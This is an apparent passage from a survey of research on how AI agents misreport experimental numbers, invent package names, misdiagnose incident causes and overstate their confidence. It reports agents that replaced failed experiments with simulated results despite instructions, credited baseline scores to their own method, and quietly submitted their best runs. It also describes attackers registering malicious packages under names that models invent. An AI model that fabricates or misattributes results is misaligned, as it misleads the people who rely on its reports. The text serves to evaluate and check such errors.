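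Annotators examined 256 numbers from 18 submissions. For each one, they saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries in the agent's result files, and could open other files. They set aside 45 numbers that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the result that the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the files only as something other than what the paper described, and 6 had no source. The misattributed numbers made up 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 81 percent after the researchers corrected for how they drew the sample.

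One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that score belonged to the baseline. Another paper reported the result of a single run as the average of three. None of the six numbers without a source could be proven to be fabricated. Some came from earlier publications, and the agent may have computed others while writing and not saved them.

The 81 percent figure is less reliable than it looks, because result files contain so many numbers that a wrong number usually matches one of them. When the researchers altered the last digits of 1,351 reported numbers, 87 percent of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. An invented number might match about as often, and an annotator could then label it misattributed. The count of 47 out of 53 is 89 percent, so that count alone would be about the same if the agents had made up every unsupported number.

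The kind of match is better evidence. Many of the matching entries were closely related to the reported result, such as the same measure from a different run, and matches like these are less likely to occur by chance. A few do look accidental, such as one paper's overhead factor of 1.57, which matched only a log line for a step that took 1.57 seconds.

The benchmark's judge model also recorded more misreporting than invention. It failed agents on 52 percent of the criteria that compare the paper with the code, for example when a paper reported 400 rounds of training and the logs showed 320. It failed them on 1 percent of the criteria about hard-coded values. Misreporting is probably the more common error in these papers, but the exact split is uncertain, and it comes from one benchmark and two annotators on the research team.

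### Which checks catch which errors

The obvious check is to search the agent's files for the number. It accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also looks at labels. It first finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label each entry:

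score = shared words ÷ √(distinct words in both sets together × words in the paper's context)

The best entry must score at least 0.12. Finally, the program repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are nearby values such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583. It approves the reported value only if that value scores higher than every decoy.

For example, one paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than the decoys, so the program approved the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the program did not approve it.

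| Check | Traceable numbers accepted, of 158 | Unsupported numbers accepted, of 53 | Altered numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number appears in the files | 158 | 50 | 87.4% |
| The surrounding words match | 95 | 8 | 18.9% |
| The number beats its decoys | 104 | 16 | 3.8% |
| The words match and the number beats its decoys | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 judges the best-matching entries | about 150 | 19 | not tested |

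Comparing the words catches most misattributed numbers. The decoys also help catch a made-up number that happens to match an entry with a plausible label. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all six numbers that had no source but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones, so a model's approval is weak evidence that a number comes from the experiment it is attributed to.

The strict program did not approve 126 numbers, but 80 of them were traceable, so a person has to check unapproved numbers before anyone calls them wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also stress that approval shows only where a number came from, so the experiment behind it may still be worthless.

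### The earlier figure of 80 percent

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated experimental results in 80 percent of cases. That is eight of ten tasks, all run by Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. With only ten tasks, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 97 percent.

In the eight tasks, the reported results rested on synthetic or placeholder data. According to the logs, this often began when an experiment failed to run and the agent generated simulated results instead, even when it had been instructed not to fabricate anything. Simulated results can appear in a results file under the right label, so a program that matches numbers to labels would accept them. A checker therefore also has to read the code that wrote the file.

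In later results on *Into the Unknown*, 114 of 135 submissions (84 percent) failed the integrity check, but a submission could fail on a single criterion, for example by giving the wrong number of training runs. The outcome also depended on the judge. In a sample of 30 submissions, the official judge passed 6 and a second judge passed 12.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval (2026) made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all. The numbers were real, but selecting the best ones made them misleading. None of these later studies repeated the MLR-Bench test with newer models, so they don't show how far the rate of invented data has fallen.

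### Invented package names

Invented software packages are easier to count. A package is reusable code that people publish, usually in a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish there, so an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can upload malicious code under one of them. A developer who follows the model's advice then installs that code.

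*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) examined 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7 percent of those named by open-source models didn't exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented package names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The rates ran from 3.6 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, with DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, at 4.8 percent. So the best open models had caught up with the commercial ones, which had hardly improved since 2024.

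Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7 percent for eight of them on Python tasks. Retrieval, which supplies the model with relevant reference material before it answers, cut the rate to 11.5 percent. Churilov didn't test agents that can look packages up, and their rates may be lower.

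The first versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, from 4.6 to 6.1 percent, partly because Churilov had counted correct code as wrong. Python code can import a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, programmers install "scikit-image" but write "import skimage". Churilov removed such cases, checked the remaining names against the live registries and made some smaller corrections. These changes lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. The distinction still matters to developers because a command to install "skimage" refers to a different package.

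### Why a recurring name is still not evidence

A name may be invented even if a tool gives it every time. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Code Creates Major Security Risk Through 'Package Hallucinations'* (2025), 43 percent of the invented names in the original study recurred across queries. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented.

Churilov suggests two reasons why different models invent the same package names. Tutorials and forum posts often call a package by an informal name, and several companies train their models on the same posts. Models also extend naming conventions to packages that don't follow them. In both cases the models make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence that a name is correct.

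Some methods for detecting inventions ask a model the same question several times and look for conflicting answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such conflicts as a sign that the model lacks a stable answer. They are a good reason for suspicion, but an answer that stays the same may still have no source.

A developer who looks up a package name may find it in a registry even though a model invented it, because someone can register the name after models start recommending it. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an experiment by Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli". Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months.

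People seem to rarely register the package names that models invent. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had become real packages within about six months, and at least one of those packages was malicious. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a program flagged 179 package recommendations from locally run coding models. About half of the names didn't exist, and the rest existed but had suspicious registry entries. Developers are safer following a link from the official documentation of the software they want than searching the registry for the name the model gave.

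### Does scoring reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models invent details partly because common tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one model guesses and is right one time in ten, while the other responds "I don't know."

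| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score if an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |
| Model that admits gaps | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

With no penalty for errors, the model that made 36 errors wins. If each error deducts L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. Guessing raises the average score only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 75 percent for a penalty of 3.

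The 2026 version of the argument, in *Nature*, tests four models on 4,326 factual questions. The researchers had each model answer twice and withhold its answer if the two disagreed. This cut errors, but Gemini 3 Pro's share of right answers fell from 71 to 61 percent. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a method that makes the model more reliable. The researchers propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can decide whether to guess.

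Besides scoring, their explanation involves the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that invented references don't fit this half of the explanation well. Real publications usually appear in many places, yet models are known for making up fake ones. They suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database.

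Others doubt that better scoring could remove the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee that models will sometimes invent things, and that scoring only makes this worse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* counters that a model can always decline to answer. Declining helps only when the model can tell it is unsure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not be a guess, because a model may have learned a common misconception.

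Stating the penalty wasn't enough in the experiment either. When each error lost them 3 points, all four models scored below zero in their normal mode, so they would have done better by never answering. Users also rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

Training may work better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This supports the idea that incentives matter, though it doesn't show how much of the problem existing tests have caused. The finding also has little bearing on misattributed numbers. An agent that reports the baseline's score as its own method's already has the right number in its files, and rewarding "I don't know" wouldn't make it copy that number instead.

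### Tracing a detail to its source

When a decision depends on a number, name or quotation, the engineer should ask the agent which file and line, or which command, it came from. The engineer then has to open the file or rerun the command, because an agent can invent a source as easily as a number.

If the agent cites a line in the server log as the source of the 41 seconds, the engineer checks that the line contains that number, that it is about the mail server, that the figure is an average, and that it covers the evening of the duplicates. If a script produced the figure, the engineer reads the script to see whether it measured response times or simulated them. If the agent calculated the figure, the engineer asks for the inputs and repeats the calculation.

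To check a quotation, the engineer searches the source for the exact words and reads the sentences around them. The engineer also checks that any cited document contains the claim, since a real document may not. If no source turns up for a detail, the engineer marks it "unsupported", because the agent may have made it up or may have worked it out without saving the steps.

Teams can avoid some of this work by having a program insert numbers into reports directly from the results files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think this would have prevented most of the misattribution they found.

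Software can also help with the tracing. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and copies its transcript. A language model groups the records into steps and links them with labels such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report, follow the links back to a test run or a file, and open the original record.

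In one demonstration, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. After the function passed its first tests, the agent added a second test and handling for missing nodes. The final report mentioned one passing run, but the links showed which test covered which behaviour.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions and did not measure whether reviewers find more errors or work faster with it. They also warn that the links can be incomplete or wrong, because a model infers them. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) suggests how often that might happen. An agent compared 2,335 public claims, most of them about climate, with the evidence for each. It was right 79 percent of the time when it labelled the evidence as supporting a claim, and 53 percent when it reported that evidence was missing. If LEDGER's links are about as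 reliable, a reviewer can use them to decide which record to open first but still has to read it.

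## Diagnoses that name a wrong or unproven cause

Tracing every number in a diagnosis to a log doesn't show that the diagnosis is right. In the duplicate-email case, the log may show that the mail server was slow on Tuesday and that customers got duplicates that day. Saying that customers got duplicates because the server was slow also implies that there would have been no duplicates if the server had answered quickly and everything else had stayed the same. A log can't record what would have happened, so the best evidence comes from changing the suspected cause and watching the result.

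Two things can occur together without one causing the other. A sale on Tuesday could have slowed the mail server and also led impatient customers to click the order button twice. A faster server would then not prevent the duplicate orders.

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, tested whether models can find causes by experiment. They simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. Each model had 15 experiments to find a repair among about 25 controls, and had to explain the cause. A repair counted as working if it recovered at least 90 percent of the best possible improvement. On 54 test systems, GPT-6 Astra found a working repair for about 53 percent, and gave both a working repair and a correct explanation for 43 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 did both for 17 percent. It repaired 36.5 percent of a larger set and a similar share of these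 54, so about half of its working repairs came with an explanation that failed the check. Some of those explanations may have been partly right, since the check covered several details of each system.

### Why a working repair doesn't prove the cause

Suppose the agent blames the mail server for duplicate emails, the shop switches to another server, and the duplicates stop. The switch also restarted the programs that send the emails, and the sale had ended by then, so either could be the real reason. Some repairs also hide a symptom whatever its cause, such as a filter that drops any second email about the same order.

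Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, scored diagnosis and repair separately on 90 problems in running test systems. Depending on the agent and its model, diagnoses were right in 38.1 to 72.6 percent of cases and repairs worked in 40.4 to 78.5 percent. These totals don't show how often a repair worked after a wrong diagnosis, and the more often that happens, the weaker a working repair is as evidence for the stated cause. Suppose an agent's diagnoses are right half the time, and its repairs work in 80 percent of cases after a right diagnosis and 40 percent after a wrong one. The chance that the diagnosis behind a working repair was right is then

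(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

Leith's figure of about 90 percent accuracy for root causes may be somewhat too high because it depends on whether repairs worked.

### Four possible outcomes

A score of "right" or "wrong" for the final answer hides differences that matter to whoever has to write the repair.

| Outcome | What the agent might write | Score if only the named cause counts |
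|---|---|---|
| Right cause, right reasoning | "The mail server took 40 seconds to answer, so after 30 seconds the queue gave the job to a second worker." | Right |
| Right cause, wrong reasoning | "The mail server was slow, so it sent each message twice." | Right |
| Right component, wrong cause | "Someone had set the mail server to copy every message." | Wrong, or half right |
| Wrong altogether | "Customers clicked the order button twice." | Wrong |

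A diagnosis can also be unsupported even when it names the right cause and contains no false step, as the agent's original guess about the slow server was.

### How agents go wrong on cloud incidents

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six open models on recorded faults from two cloud applications. Each model received the alerts a fault had triggered and information about how the system's parts depend on each other. It had to propose three causes, each with a location, a fault type and the path the fault took through the system.

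The best model, Qwen 3 32B, included the correct fault location and type among its three proposals for at most 36 percent of faults in the smaller application and 9 percent in the larger one. In the smaller application, it gave the correct location for 52 percent of faults, so it often named the right component but the wrong type of fault.

The researchers also drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures from 170 sample outputs. They then had GPT-5 check 3,073 investigations against the list, first for each proposed cause and then for the investigation as a whole.

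| What the judge examines | Failures on the list |
|---|---|
| Each proposed cause | Invented evidence; misread measurements; blaming the component that showed the symptom; a cause that came after its effect; a causal link without support; blaming one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out; arbitrary choice of evidence; evidence too weak for the claim |
| The whole investigation | Keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts; treating imagined tool output as real; excessive speculation; repeating steps without progress |
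| Both | Settling on one cause too early; invalid inference; self-contradiction; arithmetic errors |

Investigations were right at least 15 percentage points less often when they had any one of four failures: settling on an answer too early, repeating steps, choosing evidence arbitrarily, or keeping a belief after it was contradicted. This is only a correlation, since a fault that is hard to diagnose could cause both a stalled investigation and a wrong answer.

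Oddly, investigations that blamed the component showing the symptom, or that relied on weak evidence, were right more often than those without these flaws. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement to propose three causes. A model with high confidence in one cause still had to propose two more, and a flaw in either counted against the investigation even if the first answer was right. A checker who uses the list should therefore record failures separately for each proposed cause.

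The models in that study are old and mostly small, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to current tools. Its list of failures will probably stay useful for longer. Bi and Zhang (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, report that three mid-tier models that could choose their own investigation steps reached 65 to 77 percent accuracy on 90 validated incidents. Published agents with steps prescribed by their designers reached 16 to 53 percent.

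### Correct diagnoses with missing evidence

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents collected the evidence for their diagnoses. The researchers caused 754 faults of 57 types in two demonstration applications and saved what twelve diagnostic tools returned for each. When an agent calls a tool, it gets the saved output, so every agent investigates the same incident.

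For each fault, the researchers listed the facts that an agent has to see. In one case, a service received no traffic because it was looking for servers with a label that its servers didn't have. The requirement was

A and (D or (B and C)),

where A is the fact that the service has no servers connected, B is the label it looks for, C is the label its servers carry, and D is a configuration file that shows both labels. An agent that sees A and B but neither C nor D scores zero on "evidence closure", even if it names the right cause.

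The best accuracy for naming both the component and the fault type was 78 percent on one application and 68 percent on the other. GPT-5 reached 68 percent on both, but nearly half of its correct diagnoses had incomplete evidence (33.1 percent of all cases on the first application and 29.4 percent on the second). On the first application, it also named the right component but got the fault type wrong or left it out in about 18 percent of cases.

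In one incomplete investigation, an agent blamed an artificial delay in the code of a product catalogue. The alerts showed response times rising from about 2 to 4,004 milliseconds, and a search found no errors. The diagnosis was right, since the code contained an instruction to wait three seconds, but the agent never opened the code. An overloaded server or a slow network could have produced much the same alerts.

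The researchers read 100 correct investigations that had failed the evidence requirement. The scoring was too strict in only five, where the agent had proved the cause by a valid route that the researchers had overlooked. In 73 others, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message without tracing it to its source, and in the remaining 22 it had guessed between causes that its evidence couldn't distinguish.

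Guessing was easier in this test than it would be at work, because the agents got a list of the possible components and fault types. Results also depended on how the agent was run. With GLM-5.1, switching from a simple loop to OpenAI's Codex tool raised evidence closure on the second application from 38 to 81 percent, and accuracy from 55 to 67 percent.

Even with complete evidence, an agent in this benchmark can't test its diagnosis by experiment. The tools return saved answers, so the agent can't repair the label and see whether traffic resumes.

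### Scores that reward repeating the symptom

Many studies have scored free-text diagnoses with metrics that measure similarity to a reference answer but don't test whether both texts name the same cause. BLEU counts shared runs of up to four words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in context.

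Suppose the reference is "Customers received duplicate confirmation emails due to a slow mail server". A common version of ROUGE-L doubles the length of the shared sequence and divides it by the total length of both texts:

| Diagnosis | Shared sequence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Customers received duplicate confirmation emails due to a faulty order form" (wrong) | 8 words | 16 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.73 |
| "The mail host answered too slowly" (right) | 1 word | 2 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.12 |

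The wrong diagnosis wins because most of the reference describes the symptom, which the agent already knew from the question.

The same thing happens with real incidents. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. The researchers removed sentences that gave away the cause and had eight models predict it from the rest. In one incident, a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers, prevented customers from attaching files to support requests. A model instead blamed a failure in file uploading, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". The prediction scored well because it repeated the description of the failed uploads.

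People also checked 375 predictions from three of the models and judged 99 of them (26.4 percent) right. Only seven matched the reference precisely. GPT-4.1 was right in 34 of 125 cases (27.2 percent), but its average BERTScore on the five companies' reports was between about 80 and 82 out of 100. Reading that score as an accuracy rate would greatly overstate how often the model was right.

The 26.4 percent isn't a fair estimate of how well an agent diagnoses incidents, because the models saw only a short summary and had no logs to search. Many of the summaries may not have contained enough information to identify the cause. A better way to score a diagnosis is to remove its description of the symptom and ask specific questions about the rest. Clark and colleagues had a judge model answer nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diagnosis names the component where the fault began. The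 judge's verdicts matched an expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases.

### Right verdicts on vulnerable code, for the wrong reasons

Security reviews have the same problem. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly reported a use-after-free fault, where a program uses memory it has already released, but put the fault in the wrong place. The model relied on an outdated comment suggesting that the function `cache_remove` removes an entry, and took this to mean that the function releases the entry's memory. The function only takes the entry out of an index. The real fault was a few lines further down, where the program writes the entry's name to a log after releasing the entry's memory. An engineer who repaired the line the model blamed would leave the vulnerability in place.

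Two security experts read four models' explanations for 64 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. According to the paper's summary, about 60 percent of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. That figure is hard to assess because the paper doesn't break it down, and its detailed results show unverifiable claims in 19 to 34 percent of responses. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found hallucinated or causally wrong reasoning behind 30.3 percent of correct verdicts. That category is narrower, since an unverifiable claim may still be true.

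The repaired versions can show whether a particular fault led a model to call a function vulnerable, since removing that fault should then change the verdict. Depending on the model, it called both versions vulnerable in 33 to 58 percent of the pairs. Some of the repaired functions may contain other faults, but that is unlikely to explain so many of these verdicts.

For a larger test with 851 pairs, Hu and colleagues built VERA, a program that audits the model's reasoning. The model has to fill in a form that lists each variable, each operation on memory, each change of state and the final verdict. VERA then checks the form against the code and looks for contradictions within the form. Mistakes were about as common in forms with correct verdicts as in those with wrong ones. For example, the verdict conflicted with the model's reasoning in 64 percent of the forms with a correct verdict and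 59 percent of those with a wrong one.

A judge model missed 87 percent of the cases in which VERA found a mistake. The comparison is imprecise because the judge read free-form explanations while VERA checked forms. Some of the mistakes VERA found may also be omissions from the form that didn't affect the model's thinking. Still, a correct verdict was almost no evidence that the form behind it was sound.

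### Separating two causes of the duplicate emails

The shop's engineer has found 40-second delays in the mail server's log, and only the delayed orders then got duplicate emails. Suppose a software release that evening also restarted the workers, the programs that send the emails. If a worker restarts after sending an email but before confirming the job, the job stays in the queue and a second worker sends the email again. The server's log might record the connection broken by the restart as a long delay. Either the delays or the restarts could therefore have caused the duplicates.

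**The order of events can rule out a cause.** The release log shows that the workers restarted at 19:10, but the first duplicates went out at 18:40. The restart can't have caused those, though it may have caused later ones. But an earlier event is not necessarily the cause. In *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study, someone asked Codex for the root cause of an incident that had never happened. Codex found connection errors in a log and blamed a restart from 74 minutes earlier.

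To reproduce the fault, the engineer replaces the mail server in a test copy of the shop with a stand-in that waits 40 seconds before answering, then places one order. Two emails arrive. The engineer then makes the stand-in answer at once and restarts a worker just after it has sent an email, and again two emails arrive. The tests show that either cause can produce duplicates, but not which one did on Tuesday.

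The engineer first replays Tuesday's orders with both the delays and the restart, and the duplicates appear. A second replay removes only the alleged cause, the delays. The stand-in now answers within a second, but the workers still restart at 19:10. If all the duplicates disappear, they depended on the delays. If two remain just after 19:10, the restart caused those two, and the shop has two faults to repair.

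The engineer puts the delays back. If the duplicates return, they probably didn't stop for an unrelated reason, such as a change to the test copy between replays. If a fault is intermittent, the engineer needs to remove and restore the suspected cause several times.

**An engineer can test a diagnosis by predicting something new before looking.** The queue waits 30 seconds before it gives a job to a second worker. If slow answers are the cause, a delay of 25 seconds should produce one email and a delay of 35 seconds should produce two. If the restart were the cause, there would be no reason to expect this threshold. The engineer can also pick an earlier day with a slow server and no release, and predict duplicate emails for the orders delayed by more than 30 seconds. Writing the prediction down before opening that day's log is important because people and language models can both explain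 almost any result after seeing it.

### Which tests work in a live system

| Test | In a test copy | In the live system |
|---|---|---|
| Check the order of events | Cheap | Cheap, if the logs still exist and the machines' clocks agree |
| Reproduce the fault | Can take days if the fault needs realistic traffic | Rarely acceptable, because customers suffer the fault |
| Remove only the alleged cause | Cheap once the fault is reproducible | Possible if the cause has its own switch; a restart or release changes other things too |
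| Restore it | Cheap | Usually unacceptable; impossible if the cause was a one-off event |
| Predict a new observation | Cheap | Cheap, if it only needs records that nobody has looked at |

Wang, Yu and colleagues note that the same deliberately caused fault in a live system can differ in severity, duration and reach from one run to the next, because traffic, scheduling and repeated requests vary. They saved the tools' answers for this reason.

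The removal test can give the wrong answer when a failure keeps itself going. Clark and colleagues built a case in which a brief shortage of processing power made requests to a hotel-booking application time out. The application retried each request up to 30 times, and the retries kept it overloaded even after the shortage ended. An engineer who tested the shortage by removing it would therefore see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that it wasn't the cause. The test works if the engineer starts from a healthy system and runs it without the shortage.

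A symptom with two independent causes is also hard to diagnose, because removing one cause leaves part of the symptom. In the study by Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, the three leading models repaired between 0 and 6 percent of the simulated systems with two competing causes.

### When a right answer is enough

An engineer whose customers can't place orders may reasonably argue that nobody has time for experiments, and that if undoing the latest release gets orders working again, it hardly matters whether the agent understood why. *Diviner* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in large systems, draws on several thousand reviewed incidents. In some of them, reverting a change or moving traffic elsewhere ended the harm.

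Waiting for certainty can also harm customers. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) compares two agents that faced the same type of fault, a reference to a bad software version. One rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began. The other, Claude Code, identified the right service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a repair that the system's rules rejected. Its rollback came too late to take effect before the test ended the fault, so identifying the right service did not help customers.

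An engineer can reasonably act on an unproven diagnosis when the action is quick, easy to undo, and clearly shows whether it worked. A rollback usually meets these conditions, but deleting data or changing customers' accounts does not, because a wrong diagnosis could then do lasting harm. Before any restart, the engineer should save the logs and the state of any queues, since restarting may destroy evidence needed for a later diagnosis.

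The mechanism matters once someone writes the permanent repair. The agent in the shop case proposed recording each order number after sending the email and skipping numbers already on record. If restarts caused the duplicates, this would prevent most of them, because the second worker would find the number on record. If a slow mail server caused them, the repair would fail. The first worker would still be waiting for the server's answer when the second one got the job, so the number wouldn't be on record yet and the customer would get two emails. To prevent this, the worker would have to reserve the order number before sending. An engineer who tested the repair only by restarting workers would see it succeed, and the duplicates would return the next time the mail server slowed down.

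*Diviner* also describes incidents that couldn't be resolved quickly because they required repairing data, retraining models and checking several services. In these cases, a wrong explanation of the cause can lead people to repair the wrong data. If an agent can't determine the cause, the paper recommends that it report a likely direction or the next test that would separate the remaining explanations. For the shop, a useful incident record would read: "Rolled back at 19:40, duplicates stopped, cause unproven. Next test: replay Tuesday's orders with a fast mail server."

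## Stated confidence and actual accuracy

An engineer who has to act on an unproven diagnosis may ask the agent how sure it is. If the agent answers "80 percent", one case can't show whether that number is accurate, because an 80 percent chance is compatible with the diagnosis being right or wrong. To check the number, the engineer needs many diagnoses with stated confidence and known results.

### Calibration and ranking

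A tool is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 percent of the diagnoses it gives with 80 percent confidence should be right. If only half of them are, the tool is overconfident. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, a checker groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

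Ranking is a separate ability. A tool ranks well if it tends to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence values give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose five of ten diagnoses are right. A tool that assigns 50 percent confidence to all ten is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't help the engineer decide which diagnosis to check first. If another tool assigns 90 percent to the five right ones and 80 percent to the five wrong ones, it is badly overconfident, but it ranks every right diagnosis above every wrong one.

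### Three sources of a confidence figure

The simplest source is a number that the model states when someone asks for it.

A second source is the probability the model assigns to its own words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities measure how likely the wording is, so a wrong program in a familiar style can score high. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that the probability of the least likely token separated right from wrong code revisions better than a score for the whole text did, but the separation was much less clear for vulnerabilities.

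The third is agreement across repeated runs, such as whether an agent names the same cause in five fresh sessions. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that most commercial services don't provide token probabilities and that repeating every step of a long job is slow and expensive. In practice, many teams can only use the stated number.

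A stated confidence of "80 percent" needs a defined meaning, because it could refer to the cause, the proposed fix or the whole task. Confidence could also be low because the request was unclear, so Matsnev had agents report that doubt separately from their confidence in the next action. In a test where half the requests left out necessary details, agents that reported both numbers were better at deciding when to ask for clarification.

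### The Brier score and the skill score

The Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities are from what happened. Each answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average squared difference between that value and the stated probability, so lower is better.

Take ten diagnoses, each stated at 80 percent, of which five are right. Each right one contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64:

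(5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.34.

A tool that always reports 50 percent confidence scores 0.25 on any set of cases, so the confidence figures in this example are worse than no information. Exaggerating confidence doesn't help a tool, because its expected score is best when the probability it reports matches its actual estimate.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. The tool that stated 90 percent for its right diagnoses and 80 percent for its wrong ones scores 0.325, even though it ranked them perfectly.

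The skill score compares a tool's Brier score with that of a constant guess equal to the overall share of right answers. If that share is p, the constant guess scores p(1 − p), which is 0.25 here:

skill = 1 − 0.34 ÷ 0.25 = −0.36.

A perfect tool has a skill of 1. A skill of 0 means the stated numbers did no better than the constant guess, and a negative skill means they did worse.

### Coding agents that predicted their own success

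Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared agents' predicted success with their actual results on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For each task, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during the work, or after seeing the finished code change. The estimating agents could read files but not run the tests.

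| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when told to look for faults | 61% | 62% | 47% |

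The agents' confidence fell during the work by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop is weak evidence that they noticed when they were in trouble. A team that stopped runs when confidence fell would also have stopped some that would have succeeded.

Asking the agent to look for faults reduced the overconfidence. In one task, a patch was supposed to make a search service return an additional book identifier, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had given the patch an 85 percent chance of being right. The fault-finding reviewer gave it 25 percent after finding that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response.

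For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the fault-finding prompt lowered confidence by 11 points on successful patches and 12 points on failed ones, so it didn't help distinguish them. Rescaling the ordinary estimates to match past results corrected the overconfidence far better than the prompt did. The other two models' confidence fell more on failed patches than on successful ones, but they had so few successes that the difference could be due to chance.

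All the estimates were poor at separating successes from failures. Those made after the work had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58 with the ordinary prompt and 0.55 to 0.64 with the fault-finding prompt. Estimates made before the work did slightly better than the ordinary ones made afterwards, perhaps because seeing a plausible patch made the agent more confident. On one browser task, the agent's estimate rose from 45 to 82 percent after it saw the patch, but the patch failed.

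Even the fault-finding estimates had negative skill. Their Brier scores, in the order of the table, were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. Always stating each model's actual success rate would have produced better scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. A team can't know that rate before the first tasks, but it can soon estimate it well by recording results.

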